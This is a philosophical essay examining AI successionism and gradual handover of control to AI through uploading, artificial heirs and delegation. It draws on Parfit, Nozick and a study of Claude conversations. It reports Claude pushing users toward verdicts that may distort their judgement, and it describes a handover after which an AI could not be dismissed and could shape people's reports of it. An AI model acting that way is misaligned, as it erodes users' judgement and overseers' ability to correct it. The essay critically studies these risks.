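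Vox calls people like him AI successionists and says their view is increasingly influential. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us. Ruxandra Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, wrote in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that she didn't think successionism was common there. She more often met people who hoped that humans would survive in comfort while a benevolent AI decided where civilization went.

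Neither outcome has to arrive on a particular day. In a gradual handover, control over the future passes slowly from humans to AI systems, with no single moment of replacement. Agnes's life suggests an argument that we needn't fear this:

1. If people's values change in small steps, and they approve each step, the values they end up with are still their own.
2. Control over the future could pass to AI systems in small steps, with people approving each one.
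3. So the values that guide the future after a gradual handover would still be our own.

Premise 1 isn't true as it stands. By thirty-five, the injured Ned approved of how his disgust at killing had grown each year, but it was still doubtful that his pacifism was his own. We would have to add to the premise that people changed for reasons they could examine, and that nothing bypassed their judgement. Agnes mostly meets these conditions.

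Even with this addition, the conclusion doesn't follow, because changing one's values is different from giving up control. Suppose Agnes at twenty gladly gives her brother her savings, a little at a time. At the end he decides where all the money goes, though she may still hold all fifty of her convictions and his values haven't become hers.

The argument therefore works only if AI systems would be related to us roughly as Agnes at seventy is related to Agnes at twenty. People might turn themselves into AI systems. They might create AI systems as heirs, each generation a little less human than the last. Or they might stay as they are and delegate decisions until they no longer steer. In each case we need to know what would carry our values across, whether it is the right kind of cause, who approves, whether anyone can undo a step, and whether humans would still be around. (Even then the values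 could be ours without having any authority over what we should do now.)

### Turning into the successor

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that turns a patient's brain into a computer program while the patient is awake. The surgeon writes a program that copies what a thin layer of brain tissue does and gives the patient a button that switches between the tissue and the program. When the patient can't feel any difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and a computer does everything the brain did.

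The philosopher David Chalmers discusses a similar case, in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. If Dave is still Dave after each month, he is still Dave after a hundred months. This argument has the same form as the one about Agnes's hundred values, but it is stronger for Dave because he keeps all his values, whereas Agnes lost one at each step. His value overlap with his old self is still complete at the end.

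Moravec's patient can also check each step far more carefully than Agnes or Gandhi could. But if the program copies the tissue exactly, he will say that he feels no difference, whether or not he has lost anything. After many layers, he is judging with a brain that is mostly program, much as Ned judged his pacifism with a brain the scar had altered. The button lets him compare his brain only before and after the latest layer, not with his original brain, so errors too slight to notice could add up, as the settings did for Quinn's self-torturer. He can undo a step only until the surgeon removes the tissue.

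Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, thinks that people who hope to survive in this way rely on two incompatible views of identity. They are usually transhumanists, who want technology to free us from limits such as ageing and death. Weir asks you to imagine a "hemisphere upgrade", in which surgeons replace half your brain with silicon circuits. You naturally want to know whether the person who wakes up will be you, and it seems there must be a definite answer.

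If there must be a fact about whether the half-silicon person is you, then identity is something over and above physical and psychological continuity, and transhumanists need a reason to think it would survive the move to silicon. Their usual reason is that identity is only a matter of continuity. But Weir argues, following Parfit, that identity would then matter less than we thought. We would have to decide how much continuity is enough for the half-silicon person to count as you, and nothing important could depend on a partly arbitrary decision. You would also survive if a technician uploaded you to one computer but not if she uploaded you to two, which is the problem of Lefty and Righty again. So transhumanists' reason for wanting to become posthuman requires identity to be a deep fact, but their reason for thinking they can requires it to be a shallow one.

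He considers whether transhumanists could show that survival matters even if it consists only in continuity, or that uploading preserves us even if identity requires more than continuity. He finds both replies unconvincing. Transhumanists might instead find a reason for becoming posthuman that doesn't depend on surviving, but he thinks this would appeal to fewer people and justify only much milder enhancements.

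This is a serious problem for someone who wants to live for ever, but less so for someone who mainly wants her values to last. Weir notes that, according to Parfit, you can reasonably want a future person to carry out your plans without minding whether that person is you. A faithful upload of Agnes at twenty would be a more reliable trustee of her fund for strangers than Agnes at seventy.

A faithful upload, however, has only the abilities of the original, and transhumanists hope for far more. Weir quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks machines have vastly more potential for intelligence than brains. A mind that realized this potential might resemble Carlsmith's galaxy Joe more than Dave. The operations that keep someone's values intact don't by themselves make that person a plausible successor to humanity, and the enhancements that might do so put those values at risk. Enhancing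 someone gradually doesn't remove the risk, since Agnes lost all her convictions gradually.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that we would be the first species "to design our own descendants", and he hoped for a successful merger with AI. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports that his examples of merging ranged from electrodes in the brain to becoming close friends with a chatbot. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who reject successionism still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided they are transformed versions of us. A successor does have a better claim to continue someone if it is a transformed version of that person, but this only helps the people who are transformed. A biologist at the New York meeting predicted that only a select group would make the transition, which would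 leave other people's enhanced selves in charge of everyone else.

Companies already build chatbots from a person's messages and other records, so that people can leave a version of themselves behind. Anna Strasser and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, report that people who weren't philosophers couldn't tell its answers from his, and that even experts found it difficult. They ask whether a person could in some sense continue in such a replica. They think the answer might come in degrees, and illustrate this with a slightly faulty teleporter. One traveller might come out with a new favourite flavour of ice cream, while an astrophysicist might come out believing that the Earth is flat. They suggest that a replica could extend someone's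 personhood without being that person.

The replica's links to Dennett are like the apparent memory of Parfit's climber, which came from his companion's report. The system wrote as Dennett would because it had learned from his writing. Such links count on Parfit's widest reading, which accepts any cause, but not if only the normal cause will do. It's also unclear whether the system held any of Dennett's values or only predicted what someone who held them would write. But Dennett's approval was unusually complete. He agreed beforehand that no third parties would have access to the replica and that it wouldn't outlive him, and his colleagues deleted it after his death.

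### Heirs who are less human each time

In one hypothetical family, the grandchildren have brain implants, their children grow up mostly with AI tutors, the next generation has artificial bodies, and the one after that builds its children in a laboratory. Every generation loves and raises the next. This might satisfy Panickssery's condition that each generation endorse and produce its successor, and Hanson could count the last generation as our descendants because it inherited our culture. Upbringing passes on the values, and it is as normal a cause as any, but each generation can still lose a few until none remain.

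The AI systems that companies build now learn from an enormous amount of human writing instead of growing up in families. That writing is why the researcher in New York thought the human spirit would live on, but people have written in defence of almost everything anyone has ever valued. A system that has learned from all of it can describe Agnes's convictions at twenty, her convictions at seventy, and those of the landlord she couldn't stand, but being able to describe a conviction doesn't mean acting on it. Which convictions guide what the system does depends heavily on further training, and the companies decide what that training rewards.

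Some philosophers defend replacement without claiming that the successors' values would be ours. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. If we become able to create artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, he thought, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. This argument doesn't require a gradual handover. If the successors' lives would be so much better, a slow handover would only delay them.

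In 2024, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça more cautiously suggested preparing AI successors as an insurance policy, in case something like runaway climate change or a pandemic wiped us out. Someone can approve of this without wanting a handover while humans are still here.

A published reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), objects that the effort of creating successors might be better spent on avoiding extinction. The successors might also fail as insurance if a rogue AI caused the extinction, because it might take their computing power for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça had answered that a network of successors might resist it. But a network capable of that could presumably have saved the humans too.

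The reply also considers a world of successors in which nobody is conscious. If beliefs, desires and memories are just states that do certain jobs in a mind, an unconscious system could be psychologically continuous with you, and on Parfit's account you might survive as that system. But few people would want extra years of life with no awareness of anything, even if they spent them acquiring encyclopaedic knowledge or playing the piano brilliantly. Likewise, it isn't obvious that a world of unconscious systems would have much value, however brilliant their science and art.

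Whether a step can be undone also depends on whether the AI successors are conscious. If they are, we would need an extraordinarily good reason to switch them off, so the generation that creates them probably commits all later generations to sharing the planet with them. If they aren't, we may be free to switch them off, but we would have much less reason to want them as heirs. Whoever approves their creation will do so without having asked the successors or the people who would have preferred that everyone have human grandchildren.

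### Delegating until nobody steers

Control can pass to AI without anyone altering a brain or building a successor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how. According to the summary in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), AI systems will outcompete people in more and more roles in the economy and culture. As those systems come to need people less, people will be less able to keep them in line with human values.

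Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover* (2026), describes a political version of this problem. Today, even officials who want to be tyrants need workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the military, and both can refuse. If machines did both jobs, a president or a small group could take over without anyone else's cooperation.

Suppose a foundation gives money to strangers, and its three trustees together read 2,000 applications a year. They let an AI system sort the applications, then rank them, then draft the decisions, and finally send them. It does each job well, so they approve each change. Meanwhile, applicants have started using AI too, and the foundation now gets 200,000 applications a year. At twenty minutes each, reading the original 2,000 took 667 hours. Reading 200,000 would take about 67,000 hours, a full year's work for more than thirty people. The trustees can't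 take the job back, even if they are still as good at it as before.

One commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a LessWrong post, argued that people need to keep human institutions in place if they want to be able to take control back, but that this is unlikely to be enough because the institutions may atrophy. A board of trustees, for example, could go on meeting every month for years without any member knowing how to judge an application.

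If the trustees' values haven't changed but the system now favours something else, the grants don't express the trustees' values, however gradual the shift was. If their values have followed the system's choices, the trustees will be content with the grants, but the system may have caused that contentment, as happened with the conspiracy theorist in Bob's case. The values guiding the delegated grants are the trustees' own only if the trustees could still notice a bad decision and change how the system decides.

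It can also produce results that nobody would choose. Imagine two newspaper owners who would both like the press to keep human editors. If only one switches to an AI editor, she will save money and win readers, and the other will go bankrupt. Each is better off switching whatever the other does, so both switch. Each approved her own change, but they end up with a press that neither wanted, and neither has changed her mind about human editors. Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI assistants to compete with unaided people before autonomous systems do. If those teams work faster but their work expresses somewhat different values, they could outcompete unaided people in the same way.

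| | People alter themselves | People create heirs | People delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the values across | Copied or slowly changing mental states | Upbringing, or training on human writing | Nothing, unless people can still correct the systems |
| Whether the cause is the right kind | Only if a normal cause isn't required | Yes for upbringing, doubtful for training | Doubtful if the systems also shape what people want |
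| Who approves | Each patient | Each generation of parents or builders | Managers, customers and voters, each for a small part |
| Whether a step can be undone | Until the old tissue is gone | Only by getting rid of the heirs | In principle, but less and less in practice |
| Whether humans remain | Those who don't take part | For as long as some people have human children | Yes |

### How people rate a conversation that distorts their judgement

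People may have to decide whether to hand over more control while taking advice from the AI systems that would gain it. It therefore matters whether they would disapprove if something were going wrong. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence on this in conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

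They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for such distortion. For value judgements, they looked for users who handed moral questions over to Claude, from mild cases where a user occasionally asked what Claude thought to severe cases where users systematically relied on its moral judgement.

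The sample consisted of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models screened and rated the conversations and summarized the common patterns. In one pattern, users spent from fifteen to more than two hundred exchanges asking whether a partner was manipulating them or whether they had behaved badly. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, but made little effort to find out what the users wanted from a relationship. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, and few argued with it.

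Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when the conversation showed that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average only when there were signs that the user had made a judgement or acted against her own values.

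The low ratings are partly a result of the method, so they are less reassuring than they seem. Sharma and colleagues could usually tell that someone had acted against her values only if she said so, for example by telling Claude that she regretted sending a message it had written for her. Someone who has just said that is unlikely to give a thumbs up. So ratings fell when people had noticed a problem, but stayed high when they had come to believe something false and mostly still believed it. In the main sample, the researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't her own, but they would have seen one only if she had recognized it within the same conversation. They compare this kind of distortion to losing oneself in a relationship and realizing it years later.

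These findings are limited because users who rate conversations may be unlike those who don't. They also rated whole conversations, so we don't know how they would have rated a different answer. The Claude models' severity ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. And a woman who asks whether her husband is manipulating her may be right to accept the answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

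Still, the ratings are a reason not to rely on approval given at the time. If people approve at least as often when their judgement may be slipping as when it isn't, their approval is no evidence that their judgement is sound. Training an assistant on such approval may not fix this. Developers often guide an assistant's training with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues had one choose among as many as 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses. It chose disempowering answers about as often as they came up without it.

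Approval from the people who build AI may have a different weakness. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that working on something so dangerous creates a painful tension, and that ideas portraying these people as heroes building a good future spread among them. Successionism is one such idea, though not the most common. This might explain why people believe it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The wish to feel heroic may also influence people who quit AI companies in protest.

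Some people close to the technology accept a handover less because they approve of it than because they see no way to avoid it. One man at a large AI company told Teslo that permanent human disempowerment wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any alternative. Frankfurt thought a person could make a desire his own by accepting it with weary resignation. But this man has resigned himself to an outcome he still doesn't desire, so his acceptance can't make that outcome an expression of his values.

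### While humans are still here

In delegation, and perhaps in the other cases, humans live on alongside the AI systems that have taken over. Robert Nozick's theory of identity, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), is useful here because it makes identity depend on what else exists. On his view, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier thing's closest continuer, meaning that it grew out of the earlier thing, is close enough to it, and is closer to it than anything else is.

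He illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a real group of philosophers whose members fled the Nazis. Suppose three members reach Istanbul, keep meeting there, and hear that all the others are dead. If so, they are now the Vienna Circle. After the war they learn that nine other members have been meeting in America all along. The American group is therefore the Vienna Circle, and the Istanbul group was an offshoot.

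AI systems that learned from human writing could be in the position of the three in Istanbul. As long as billions of humans are alive, they are a far closer continuation of humanity than any AI system is. Gradually delegating control to AI systems would put an offshoot in charge, but it would never make the systems us. If every human died, the systems might become the closest continuer left, so their claim to be us would depend on our extinction. But Nozick also required a continuer to be close enough, so humanity wouldn't have become chimpanzees if only chimpanzees had survived.

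The answer is less clear if some people alter themselves and others don't. The altered branch might keep more of humanity's ambitions, and the unaltered branch more of its family life and human bodies. Which branch is closer to the original humanity depends on how much each feature counts, and Nozick let this depend on what the person cares about. Humanity as a whole has no settled answer, because the two branches would disagree about what matters.

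Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, finds a related problem within a single life. He imagines a Jewish man during the Holocaust who can save his family only by convincing the Nazis that he is one of them. The man cannot lie, so he makes himself a sincere Nazi. What counts as close to his old self now depends on his new concerns, and by that measure he may well be the same person. Barrette thinks Nozick's theory seems to let people keep their identity through any such revolution, and he proposes that only changes that track value should preserve it. But then we would have to know which values are better before we could say whose they are. A successor free to choose the measure could likewise count itself as humanity's true heir, whatever it had become.

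### If identity was never what mattered

Supporters of succession have a good reply to much of this. Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in survival, so perhaps it shouldn't trouble anyone that an AI system isn't literally us or our closest continuer.

This reply helps people who want to alter themselves. If Dave's upload has all his memories and values, it may be an empty question whether the upload is Dave, and a second upload needn't weaken his connection to the first. The reply also weakens Weir's dilemma, because on Parfit's Moderate Claim psychological connections still justify some special concern, although, as Weir notes, Parfit thought it should be modest compared with what we ordinarily feel. But these connections fade as a mind changes, so the reply supports a faithful upload much better than it supports a posthuman who shares almost nothing with Dave except a chain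 of steps.

This reasoning gives less support to a handover to artificial heirs, because Relation R doesn't join parents to their children. Supporters who defend artificial heirs must also claim that what matters is that good lives exist, whoever lives them. At the New York meeting, the organizer, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He thought that if AI could carry the flame further, we should consider letting it.

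The Vox reporter, Sigal Samuel, replied that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us. This doesn't refute the argument, because conscious successors would be valuable to themselves too, and their happiness would be a real good. But their happiness wouldn't cancel the claims of people who are already alive and want to go on living and having children. If the successors' good lives justify succession, it also doesn't matter whether the handover happens in small steps or with people's approval. A slow handover that everybody approved of would be a disaster if the successors turned out to be miserable. Someone who defends succession in this way is no longer arguing that its result would be ours.

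The reply does not help with delegation. Nobody doubts that the foundation's trustees are still the same people, but they have lost their say over where the money goes, and they can object to that whatever the truth about identity.

Alexander defends AI control on different grounds. He condemns successionism, by which he means AI systems taking over by killing humans or overriding their interests. But he thinks humans might reasonably put AI systems that share their values in charge. He sees government as a service provider, and thinks that if robots could make better laws than human politicians, we should let them, just as we'd let them collect the rubbish. He adds that the alternative may not be present-day democracy, since a few people with machine workers and soldiers could make themselves permanent dictators.

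That is a better defence of delegation than the argument from gradual change, because it depends on whether AI systems serve people's interests and whether people can tell, not on whether the systems are our heirs or their values grew out of ours. The comparison with rubbish collection is limited, because a town can dismiss its contractor. Teslo understands Alexander to favour a version in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI shares their values, and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. She asks how they could ever be sure, and when most of humanity would get to consent. After such a handover, nobody could dismiss the AI, and the main evidence that it still served people well would be their own reports, which it could influence.
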